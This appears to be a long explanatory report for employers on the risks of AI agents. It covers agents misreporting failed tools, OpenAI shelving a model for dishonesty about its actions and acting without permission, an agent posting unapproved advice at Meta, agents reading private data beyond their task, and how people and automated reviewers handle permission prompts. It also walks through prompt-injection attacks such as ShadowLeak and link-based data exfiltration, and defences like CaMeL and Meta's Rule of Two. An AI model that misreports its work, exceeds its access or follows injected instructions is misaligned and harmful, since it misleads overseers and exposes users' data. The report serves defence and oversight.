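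Guo and colleagues suggest two causes. Developers train models to give answers that look helpful and complete, and a fluent answer can look that way even when nothing supports it. Tool failures also usually reach the model as a short line of text among many others, with no instruction on how to respond, so the agent may treat them as minor glitches and carry on.

An employer can partly address the second cause with clearer instructions. The researchers took three of the models that had done badly and gave them a few sentences of instructions not to guess and to report any problems. The share of misleading answers in these cases fell from 64% to 25% for one model, from 83% to 50% for another, and from 78% to 30% for the third.

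The answer format also mattered. When the researchers stopped requiring a fixed format, such as a choice from several options, the share of unreported failures fell by 22.5 to 40 percentage points. Employers often ask for fixed formats because other software has to read the result. A shop that makes its agent close every complaint as "refunded" or "rejected" would benefit from adding a third option, "could not determine".

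More capable models don't necessarily report their work more honestly. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks on its own from start to finish. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become worse than its predecessor in two respects: it wasn't always honest with users about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission.

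News reports differ on how bad this was. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), which summarizes an article from the newsletter Platformer, reports that the model "regularly" deceived users, which is stronger than Zeff's wording. None of these reports gives a rate. They also differ on what happened to the model. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes a delay, while Zeff and Ray describe a cancellation.

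OpenAI found the problem in its own tests, where researchers can compare a model's reports with what it did over many tasks. A customer who saw only the reports would have had trouble discovering it. When OpenAI launched Dots the next day, its executives assured users that the agents would run on the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The company considers Astra much better aligned, but users mostly can't verify that themselves.

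### Advice that nobody approved at Meta

An agent's false statement can also cause harm when a person acts on it. In March 2026, an agent at Meta posted advice on an internal company forum without anyone's approval. Someone followed the advice, which exposed data.

Fact-checking policies mainly address the employee who prompts the tool, reads the draft and decides whether to share it. In this incident, the agent posted its advice by itself, so the advice skipped that employee's check and reached people on a forum where they would normally expect answers from colleagues. As in ordinary chatbot use, a person still decided whether to act on the advice, and checking it first, as the usual policy requires, might have prevented the exposure. Requiring approval before the agent posted would have restored the employee's check, but only if the approver knew enough to see that the advice was bad.

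### What to check instead of the summary

The most direct alternative is to ignore the agent's summary and check the results after it has finished. If the agent reports a refund, the employee looks for it in the billing system. This catches any claim about an action that never happened. It fails when the agent has changed the records the employee checks, as with the chair order, or has created the file he wants to confirm exists.

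The comparison therefore has to use something the agent can't change. For the furniture shop, this could be the card company's list of payments, which would still show two charges for a lamp. Ordinary software could compare every refund with that list each night. But this check would find only the kinds of error someone thought to look for. A list of payments wouldn't show that the agent had also stopped a delivery. The check would also run after the error, when it may already be too late to get the chair to the brother for his birthday.

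Programmers can run tests, which are small programs that check whether other programs do what they should. But agents often write the tests along with the code, so one misunderstanding can end up in both. An agent that mistakenly thinks the refund period is five days will write five days into both the code and the test, and the test will pass. Tests avoid this problem if someone else wrote them beforehand and the agent can't edit them.

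Even independent tests cover only part of what the user wants. Guo and colleagues mention the benchmark ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass them only by violating the specification. In a real project the contradiction would be an accident, and the user would take a pass as a sign that the work was correct.

Experienced developers nevertheless rely heavily on passing tests. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately. The developers also treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. These shortcuts save time and often work. But the agent writes its plan before it has seen most of the tool results, so approving the plan can't catch a result the agent misreads at step 12.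 Unit tests can also all pass even if the pieces don't work together.

An agent can also attach a source to each claim in its report, such as a link to the customer's email or the line in the payment record. This makes checking much quicker because the employee doesn't have to search for the evidence, but he still has to open it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, so links could lead some users to check less. A link can also lead to a real document that doesn't support the claim, or to a file the agent wrote. Links to the original email or payment system are safer than links to copies in the agent's own folder. Links also won't reveal a failed step that the report leaves out, because there is no claim to source.

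Comparing the report with the raw log can reveal those omissions. The harness can record each tool call and result as it happens, independently of the agent's description of its work. If the report mentions a downloaded file and the log contains only a failed download, the report is wrong. The agent's written reasoning often appears in the same log but deserves less trust because, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, it may not reflect what drove the agent's actions.

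Few people will read a whole log. Mitchell and colleagues describe the material as dense, long, produced very quickly, and scattered across components that can change or disappear. Ordinary software could pick out the parts worth reading, such as every call that returned an error or changed something. It could also flag any order number in a tool call that doesn't appear in any earlier message or result, because the agent must have invented it. None of these checks would catch the chair refund, because the order number was real, every call succeeded, and the report matched the log.

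Someone still has to compare that refund with the customer's payments, which reduces the time the agent saves. Casey Newton of Platformer estimated that his dot did about two hours of work for 15 minutes of his own, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*. He could spend another half hour checking the results against the original documents and still save more than an hour. If checking everything took the full two hours, he would save no time, so he would have to choose which results to check, and the agent's summary would be a poor guide for choosing them.

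## Withholding sensitive data: from what the user types to what the agent can reach

The third standard rule tells employees to keep confidential information out of their prompts.

A breach in Australia shows what employers were worried about. Between March 12 and 15, 2025, a temporary worker at the NSW Reconstruction Authority, a state government agency, uploaded an Excel spreadsheet to ChatGPT, which the agency hadn't authorized. According to the agency's *Resilient Homes Program data breach*, the spreadsheet had 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows. It contained personal information about 2,031 people involved in one of the agency's housing programs, including names, addresses, dates of birth and some health information. An earlier agency notice, *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*, called the worker a contractor and estimated that the breach affected up to 3,000 people.

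The agency announced the breach in early October, more than six months after the upload, according to GovTech Review's *NSW Reconstruction Authority reveals serious data breach* (2025). The agency has no evidence that the data is publicly available or that a third party has accessed it. But a copy on another company's servers is hard to take back, and the NSW Reconstruction Authority still listed the period of exposure as "Ongoing" in its breach register in March 2026.

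The agency has since limited manual downloads from its core systems, blocked uploads of personal information to AI tools, and improved its training. These measures make sense for a chat tool, but an agent connected to the same records could read them without anyone downloading or uploading anything.

### One permission, many things to read

A user who connects an agent to a mailbox, drive or business account usually approves the connection once. That approval can cover everything in the account, including messages that arrive next month. The agent then chooses which messages to open and, if it has tools for sending, where their contents go. Keeping sensitive details out of the prompt does not limit what the agent can open or send.

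The data can then end up in the wrong place in three ways:

- The model provider receives it. Most models run on a provider's computers, so when the agent opens an email, the harness sends the text there.
- Another task or a colleague receives it. An agent that read a salary file while preparing a budget may still have the figures in its context or memory when it answers a question in a team's Slack channel.
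- A tool call carries it out of the company, for instance in an email, a file upload or a web request.

Chatbot policies focused on the risk that the model provider would store sensitive data or train on it. Employers can largely limit this risk by contract, or by running a model on their own computers. But even a perfect contract doesn't prevent an approved agent from telling a colleague someone's salary or emailing it to a stranger.

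### Agents that read more than the job needs

An agent can collect personal data it doesn't need even without an attacker. In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) gave ten agents 1,182 tasks that they could complete without reading anything outside a scope the researchers had set in advance. In one kind of task, an agent needed two laboratory results from a patient's record and could request either those two fields or every field in the record. In others, it could load a patient's full history when the user had asked for today's readings, or open a file whose name contained an instruction not to read it.

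The agents read sensitive data beyond the scope in 7% to 52% of cases. The agent with the lowest rate also completed the fewest tasks, at 54%, and agents that completed more tasks generally went beyond the scope more often. This trade-off doesn't seem inevitable, because GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 each completed about 86% of tasks, but GPT-5.1 went beyond the scope in 21% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 52%. Both models are now old, so the gap between them is more informative than the rates themselves.

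Agents may also read private records to avoid waiting for the user. *PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with tasks that each required one missing fact. To book a ride from the airport, for example, an agent needed the arrival terminal. It could get the same answer by asking the user, checking a public flight-tracking page, or opening the user's private travel account, which also contained passport details.

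Five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, opened the confidential source in 30% of runs on average. When the researchers told the models that the user couldn't respond, the average rose to 45%. The most cautious model went from 10% to 42%, because much of its caution had come from asking the user. This is a problem for agents that work overnight, when nobody is there to answer.

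Telling the models to protect the user's privacy and prefer the least intrusive source lowered the average only from 30% to 29%. Labeling each source as minimally, slightly or extremely intrusive lowered it to 23%, and combining the labels with the instruction lowered it to 15%. An employer can easily add such labels, but even with both measures, the agents opened the private account in about one of every seven runs when they didn't need to.

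### Messages that tell colleagues too much

Some jobs require an agent to read sensitive material and then leave the right parts out of what it writes. *AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested this by running agents on working email, chat and calendar software filled with invented records. In 389 tasks, the agents had to find information and then send or post something. Across five models, 46.8% of tasks ended with a message or post that disclosed at least one protected fact. Adding a general instruction to be careful about privacy reduced this to 43.0%.

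The researchers then added a second model. It first listed the facts the agent had read, noting whom each was about and where it came from. Before the agent sent anything, the second model checked each fact against the recipient and the purpose of the message, then allowed it, made it vaguer, or blocked it. This cut the share of leaking tasks to 17.8%, with almost no change in the average helpfulness score.

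Wang and Zhang also tested three versions of the privacy rule, both as instructions to the agent and as criteria for the checking model. Leaks averaged about 41% when the rules were given as instructions and about 22% when the checking model applied them. Most of the benefit therefore came from enforcing the rule, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the checking model from that of the written list of facts.

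The check still missed a lot because it could only stop facts on its list, which omitted almost 30% of the protected facts the agents had read. In one case it made a message so vague that the message no longer answered the question. Other AI models scored the results, and no human reviewed their verdicts, so the exact percentages may change.

### Narrow and temporary access

Data is safer if the agent never receives it. The principle of least privilege says that a person or program should get only the access its task requires. When the furniture shop's agent opens a complaint, the harness could let it see only that customer's orders, and remove the access when the complaint is closed. The billing tool could also return only dates, items and amounts, with no option to request the whole record.

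It is hard to decide what data a task requires. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists two problems without offering an easy answer: working out which data a request in ordinary language calls for, and granting minimal access when nobody knows at the start exactly what the agent will need. If the customer writes from her work address but ordered from her personal one, the shop's narrow rule hides the order the agent needs. The agent then has to ask for more access, and if that happens often, the employee will probably widen the rule.

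Software can also filter what the agent sees during a task. *Minim* (2026) describes a filter that runs on a trusted local system and removes sensitive content from a structured description of a web page before the agent receives it, keeping the parts the agent needs. The user doesn't have to choose between sharing the whole page and sharing none of it, but the filter can misjudge what to remove.

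Another option is to let the agent read but not send, as OpenAI's dots do when they have no assigned task. This prevents an idle agent from emailing a file to the wrong person. But the agent may still have what it read in its context or memory when it can send again, so the restriction only postpones the risk unless the harness also clears that data.

### Instructions hidden in an email

An attacker can exploit an agent's access through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in content the agent reads, such as an email. The model receives those instructions and the user's request as text in the same context, and it can't reliably determine which to follow. The attacker doesn't need the user's password, because the agent already has access to the account.

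ShadowLeak was a flaw of this kind in Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that gathers information from many sources and writes a report. According to Radware's *ShadowLeak*, one email could make the agent leak data from a user's Gmail inbox if the user had connected the agent to Gmail and it could browse the web. The attacker hid instructions in the email in tiny type or white text on a white background. The agent read and followed them, though the user saw nothing unusual and didn't have to click anything.

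The security company reported the flaw to OpenAI on June 18, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). The OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025) describes the incident as a flaw that could have led to harm.

The data left directly from OpenAI's cloud without passing through the user's computer or the employer's network, so security software in those places couldn't detect the leak. A block on uploads from office computers, which might have stopped the worker in New South Wales, wouldn't have prevented it either.

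### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

A mailbox agent can easily have all three, because the mailbox is private, anyone can email it, and the agent can reply. Willison argues that the only reliable defense is to remove one of them. He is skeptical of filters sold as catching 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying. If a filter has an independent 5% chance of missing each new wording, an attacker who sends 50 differently worded emails has a 92% chance of getting at least one past it.

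Removing private data or untrusted content often makes an agent useless, so Willison considers external communication the easiest of the three to restrict. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which became available to many ChatGPT users in June 2026, does this by limiting outgoing network requests. Hidden instructions can still reach the model and make its answers wrong, but the mode makes it much harder for an attacker to use them to extract data. It also removes some useful functions, so OpenAI's chief information security officer recommends it for people at elevated risk. Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't offer robust protection against a determined attacker.

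Opening a web page also counts as external communication, because it sends the page's address to the site's owner. An attacker can tell the agent to put private data in that address. Anthropic tried to prevent this in Claude by limiting its page-reading tool to addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, but the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened.

Ayush Paul used this exception in an attack that Willison described in July 2026. He built a site with a separate link for each letter and told the agent to find the user's profile by spelling out the user's name. Each link the agent opened revealed another letter to the site, and Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer this way. Anthropic has since removed the exception. An employer that gives an agent "read-only" web access should therefore treat every page request as a possible way to send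 data.

Lists of approved sites can have similar gaps. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could by default connect only to certain domains, including Anthropic's own. Researchers at Prompt Armor showed that hidden instructions could make it upload the user's files to the attacker's account on Anthropic's file service. The list allowed this because it restricted only which domains the agent could reach, not whose account received the files.

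### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Developers can turn the trifecta into a design rule. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change something or communicate externally

If a job needs all three properties, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the developer must validate them in another reliable way. Property C is broader than the corresponding part of Willison's trifecta. For example, it covers an injected instruction to delete a file, even if no data leaves the company.

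Meta uses an email assistant to show how a developer could remove each property. Without A, the assistant reads only messages from trusted senders. Without B, it runs in a test environment with no real data. With C restricted, it sends a message only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft.

An agent can also switch between combinations during a session, as long as the order is safe. It could start by searching the web with no access to private data, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files. Hidden instructions from a web page might still be in its context, but the agent could not send the files out. The reverse order would be unsafe, because the agent would go online with the private files already in its context.

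The furniture shop's agent has all three properties, since it reads emails from strangers, looks up customer records, and sends replies and refunds. Under Meta's rule, it would need a person's approval, which would again mean 80 prompts for 40 complaints. The shop could instead limit each session to one complaint, show the agent only that customer's orders, and let it reply only to the address on the account. This still wouldn't strictly satisfy the rule, but a hidden instruction could expose little beyond the customer's own data. Separate limits could cover refunds.

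Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes. Crane's account of the PocketOS deletion, for instance, doesn't mention any hidden instructions. Meta also cautions that a user may blindly confirm a warning, so a design that relies on approval for the third property can fail if the user doesn't check what they are approving.

### One file, two repositories

A rule that allows or forbids a whole kind of action doesn't always distinguish a routine action from a leak. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a system that permits outgoing email, where an injected instruction can still make the system send sensitive data in an email that looks plausible.

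Suppose the furniture shop's web developer asks an agent to upload last month's refund records to a repository, which stores a project's files and their history online, so that a colleague can fix the refund page. If the repository is private, only the shop's five employees can see the file, but if it is public, anyone can download the customers' names and purchases. The tool call contains the names of the file and the repository, but neither necessarily shows whether the repository is public. Blocking all uploads would prevent the leak, but it would also prevent the developer from doing an ordinary part of the job.

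A better rule compares the people who may read the data with the people who can read it at the destination. If R(x) is the set of people allowed to read file x, and D is the set of people who can read files in the repository, the harness should allow the upload only if

D ⊆ R(x)

which means that everyone who can see the repository is also allowed to see the file.

| File | Repository | Who can read it there | Result |
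|---|---|---|---|
| Refund records, for the five employees | Private | The five employees | Allow |
| Refund records, for the five employees | Private, shared with an outside designer | The employees and the designer | Block |
| Refund records, for the five employees | Public | Anyone | Block |
| Chair dimensions, for anyone | Public | Anyone | Allow |

At upload, the harness has to look up who can read the repository. Someone could still make the repository public later, exposing the file without another upload, so the same check should run when the repository's settings change.

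Text the agent writes is harder to label. If the agent combines two files, only people allowed to read both should see the result. But a model can draw on anything in its context, so the harness can't determine which files influenced a particular sentence. The cautious solution is to apply the restrictions on everything the agent has read to whatever it writes next. After opening one customer record, the agent couldn't publicly post even a spelling correction.

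Willison describes a real attack on the same boundary. GitHub offers a connector that lets agents work with the repositories it hosts. An attacker could put instructions in a public bug report. An agent with access to the owner's private repositories might read the report, follow the instructions, and copy private data into a proposed change that the attacker could see. The connector alone provided all three parts of the trifecta.

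### CaMeL: making the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind whose name is short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, tracks restrictions on individual pieces of data instead of the whole conversation. It also keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request, but not the emails, files or web pages the task involves. It writes a short program that specifies which tools to call and what to do with their results.
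2. Ordinary software, the interpreter, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. If a step involves understanding untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return information, such as a name or a summary.
4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against the security policies and allows or refuses the call.

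In one of their examples, the program reads the messages in a channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address, and sends Bob a note about a meeting at 3 p.m. An attacker who can post in the channel can't add a step to the program, such as forwarding the messages, but he might trick the quarantined model into returning his own address as Bob's. The program would then send him the note unless a policy blocked recipients taken from untrusted text, so CaMeL needs the labels as well as the fixed program.

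The same separation would probably have blocked ShadowLeak. If a user asked for a summary of today's emails, the program would have steps for reading and summarizing them, but none for opening a web address the attacker had chosen. The hidden instructions could still distort the summary.

CaMeL checks policies only as it reaches each tool call, so a long job can fail near the end. Nikolaou and colleagues added a step that checks the whole program before it starts. For example, if a company requires approval before disconnecting a computer from its network, their system can reject a program with no approval step and have the model write another.

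The protection can fail when one agent gives work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants on Slack. They hid an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent put the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

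One proposed solution sends instructions and data to the second agent separately, so its privileged model never sees the data. In tests across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels.

### What the separation costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 tasks in managing industrial equipment. It lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate channels between agents lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. The researchers ran CaMeL without any policies on where data could go, so these figures mostly reflect the effect of using a fixed program. Strict policies could reduce completion further by refusing legitimate actions.

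Most of the failures happened because the privileged model had to write the program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that opens a complaint and finds it is about a late delivery can look up the delivery, but a CaMeL agent can do this only if its program already includes that possibility. In several tests, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, which the program then treated as correct. CaMeL can therefore make an agent more likely to build on its own errors, while protecting it from attackers.

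CaMeL reduces task completion more for smaller models. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested it on 15 open-weight models, most of them small enough to run on modest hardware. With no attack under way, the average share of completed tasks fell from 59.4% to 24.9%, and the agents processed more than three times as much text. One model failed to produce a working program in 68% of runs. Only 20 of 13,935 attempted attacks succeeded.

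Xu and colleagues propose a simpler design in which ordinary software derives the security rules from the tools' descriptions. The agent can send, pay or change something only if the user has specified the recipient, amount or object in the request, or confirms the action. None of the same 13,935 attempted attacks succeeded, and the agents completed 28.1% of tasks without an attack, using less than a fifth as much text as CaMeL. But if the furniture shop's employee asks the agent to "resolve the overnight complaints" without specifying customers or amounts, the employee would have to confirm every refund.

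These designs may also be less effective for agents that type commands into a computer. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style control and another system of access rules on such agents, and in nine of ten comparisons, neither clearly reduced successful attacks, possibly because a single command can do many different things, so a check on each tool call has less information to use. The result applies only to the researchers' adaptations, but employers shouldn't assume that CaMeL's results in email and banking tasks also apply to programming.

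Stronger models also make the choice less obvious. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, none of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, and only 1.5% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. Anthropic reports no successes in 720 injection attempts against recent models with its automated reviewer. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that their attacks were fixed in advance, and cite a large public competition in which adaptive attacks succeeded against every leading model tested.

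Whether CaMeL is worth its drawbacks therefore depends on the job. An agent that processes invoices from strangers follows much the same steps each time, so a fixed program should limit it relatively little, and attackers can easily reach it through the invoices. An agent doing open-ended research has to choose its next step based on what it has just read, so keeping private data out of its reach may be more practical.

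## What people catch when an agent asks permission

Meta's Rule of Two and the design by Xu and colleagues both fall back on asking the user for permission, which works only if people refuse the requests they should. In August 2026, Anthropic published a large experiment on whether they do.

### One dangerous command per session

The results appear in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The post announced that new sessions on several of the company's plans would start in auto mode, where an automated reviewer decides which tool calls may run instead of asking the user.

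Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

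Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The miss rate, the share of dangerous actions a reviewer lets through, was therefore about 86% for people and 11% for the software. With this many testers, chance would probably shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points in either direction.

A weak reviewer can still be worth keeping if it catches what a stronger one misses. The testers mostly didn't. Anthropic reports that the automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the automated reviewer had allowed. The other two numbers follow by subtraction:

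| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Together, the testers and the automated reviewer would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is 0.6 percentage points more than the automated reviewer caught alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it missed, perhaps because the missed commands were harder for anyone to recognize. An employer that already used the automated reviewer would gain very little by also asking people about every command, at least if its staff behaved like these testers. Someone who gets one request a day might read it much more carefully, but the experiment didn't test that.

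Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's refusal rate stayed flat. The furniture shop's employee, who answers two prompts per complaint, would reach 50 prompts after 25 complaints.

This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from approving many requests, nearly all of them harmless. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two percentages come from different people. If the testers who got through 50 prompts tended to be the ones who clicked fastest, part of the drop would reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue.

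### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier figure, from March, was 93%. The company thinks a rate this high suggests many users approve by reflex. That may well be true, but we can't tell from the rate alone, because a careful user would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were harmless.

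Suppose one permission prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. The number is invented, but dangerous prompts are probably rare. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of tool calls by customers' agents appeared irreversible, and these include ordinary actions such as emailing a customer.

Suppose two users each answer 1,000 prompts, one of which asks to run a dangerous command. The first user reads them all and refuses the dangerous command, along with 29 harmless ones because she wants the agent to do the job differently. The second reads none and refuses 30 at random. Both approve 97% of the prompts, but the second user has only a 3% chance of refusing the dangerous command.

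More generally, if d is the share of prompts that are dangerous, c is the share of those that the user refuses, and f is the share of harmless prompts that the user refuses, then

approval rate = 1 − dc − (1 − d)f

If d is 0.001, a user who goes from catching no dangerous commands to catching all of them lowers the approval rate by 0.1 percentage points. Almost all of the rate depends on f, which has little to do with safety. The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret, because agents may have improved or the mix of users may have changed.

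A planted command avoids this problem. The researchers know the right answer, so they can measure c directly by counting how often people give it.

Users do reject other requests, including 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. A plan describes the work in terms the user cares about. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* wanted to know whether an action matched their intentions and whether they could undo it, and a bare command often shows neither. But people can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous one.

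When dangerous prompts are rare, reaching each one also takes hours of careful reading. If the furniture shop handles 40 complaints a day, its employee answers 80 prompts and meets a dangerous one about every 12 working days. At 30 seconds a prompt, he would read for more than eight hours to reach each one. Over a year of 250 working days he would see about 20, and if he caught only 5% of them, as the testers did late in their sessions, he would approve 19.

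### How well the testers represent real users

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published the experiment to justify a change to the product. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that people can't be expected to keep approving actions carefully. He also noted that the automated reviewer would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation, mainly of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

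The rate in real work could be higher or lower than 13.6%. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, and an employee whose own customer database is at stake may look harder. Some testers may also have reasoned that a dangerous command couldn't do much damage in a test environment. Other features should have helped them. People tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and the commands in the experiment were clearly dangerous, whereas the one that deleted PocketOS's data was harder to judge.

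It is also unclear how much the testers knew about programming. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but developers in the caption of its chart, which Willison reproduces. If many of them weren't programmers, the result applies less to software companies, though it may apply more to offices like the furniture shop's.

The experiment compares the automated reviewer with typical users, but some users are much better reviewers than that. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who manually approves every action with care. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. But users who feel careful can't be sure they are better than typical unless they have been tested.

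A reviewer that blocked everything would score 100% in this experiment, so a full comparison also needs the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless actions that a reviewer blocks. Anthropic does not report that rate from the experiment for either the testers or the software. The 89% applies only to clearly dangerous commands. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested the automated reviewer on ambiguous commands.

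Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This evidence is weaker than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,600 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though both modes were equally safe.

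### Tests where bad requests were common

Three independent tests also had people approve or refuse an agent's actions, and two of them used office tasks.

scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyzes a browser game in which players approve or deny a programming agent's commands against the clock. It covers 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who don't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading recent bank transactions. One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action.

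In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers review requests involving email, documents and purchasing. Twenty saw an ordinary prompt with a short description of the action.

| Test | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests people approved | Legitimate requests people refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One request per session | 86% | Not reported |
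| scalex.dev | About 34% | About 34% | No overall figure |
| Yan, asked about every action | 39% | 40% | 6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 50% | 55% | 8% |

People did much better in these tests than in Anthropic's, probably in part because they had reason to expect trouble. The game warned its players about threats, and Yan's participants saw an unrequested action every two or three prompts. The tests also differed in the people, the work and what counted as bad, so the rarity of bad actions may not explain the whole gap. But an employee who approves real requests all day is more like Anthropic's testers, who saw nothing wrong until the one bad command.

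The figures from Hossain and colleagues show why high catch rates may not last when danger is rare. If one request in 1,000 were unsafe and people kept refusing at the same rates, then over 1,000 requests they would refuse about 83 harmless ones and have a 45% chance of stopping the unsafe one. Most people would soon become less strict, and would then probably approve more unsafe requests too.

Even an attentive user can miss an unsafe request if the permission prompt leaves out the fact that matters, as with the refund a colleague had already paid. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, the user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the prompt doesn't show that the attached file contains raw invoice rows. Volunteers who saw more information approved fewer unsafe requests.

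Players of the game missed some harmful commands even when the evidence was on the screen. They approved `npm run analyze`, which runs a script stored in the project, 64.7% of the time, even though the agent's history just above the prompt showed that the script would send data to an outside server. They missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the disk.

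Some players caught more threats by refusing more commands. Players caught every threat in 35.2% of plays, but in just 20.8% of all plays they did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. The game's author cautions that it is not an academic study.

Some approvals in Yan's study may not have been mistakes. Of the 34 people asked about every action, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight. Nobody had requested the call, but many travelers might welcome it. Only 7 let the agent post publicly that they were traveling, and about a third let it read their bank transactions or private messages. The simulation used no real accounts, and participants averaged only about eight seconds per prompt.

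### Users who turn the prompts off

All these tests measure what people do when they see a prompt, but users of Claude Code often set it up to skip the prompt. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written an allow rule for Bash, a common shell, by June 2026. Anthropic also found that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed commands that run programs in languages such as Python. The practical difference is small, because a Python program can also delete files or send data. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

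A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. If dangerous commands were equally common in every session, and users refused 13.6% of those that triggered a prompt, they would catch about 10% overall. Allow rules would lower this share further.

In Yan's study, by contrast, another group of 35 people could set standing rules before the simulated day began, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They may have wanted prompts because they hadn't yet sat through hundreds of them. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, while the people who had to decide on everything approved 40%. The comparison isn't exact, because rules other than "ask" had already settled some cases, but wanting to be asked evidently didn't make the group stricter.

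In its February study of autonomy, Anthropic found that people supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.

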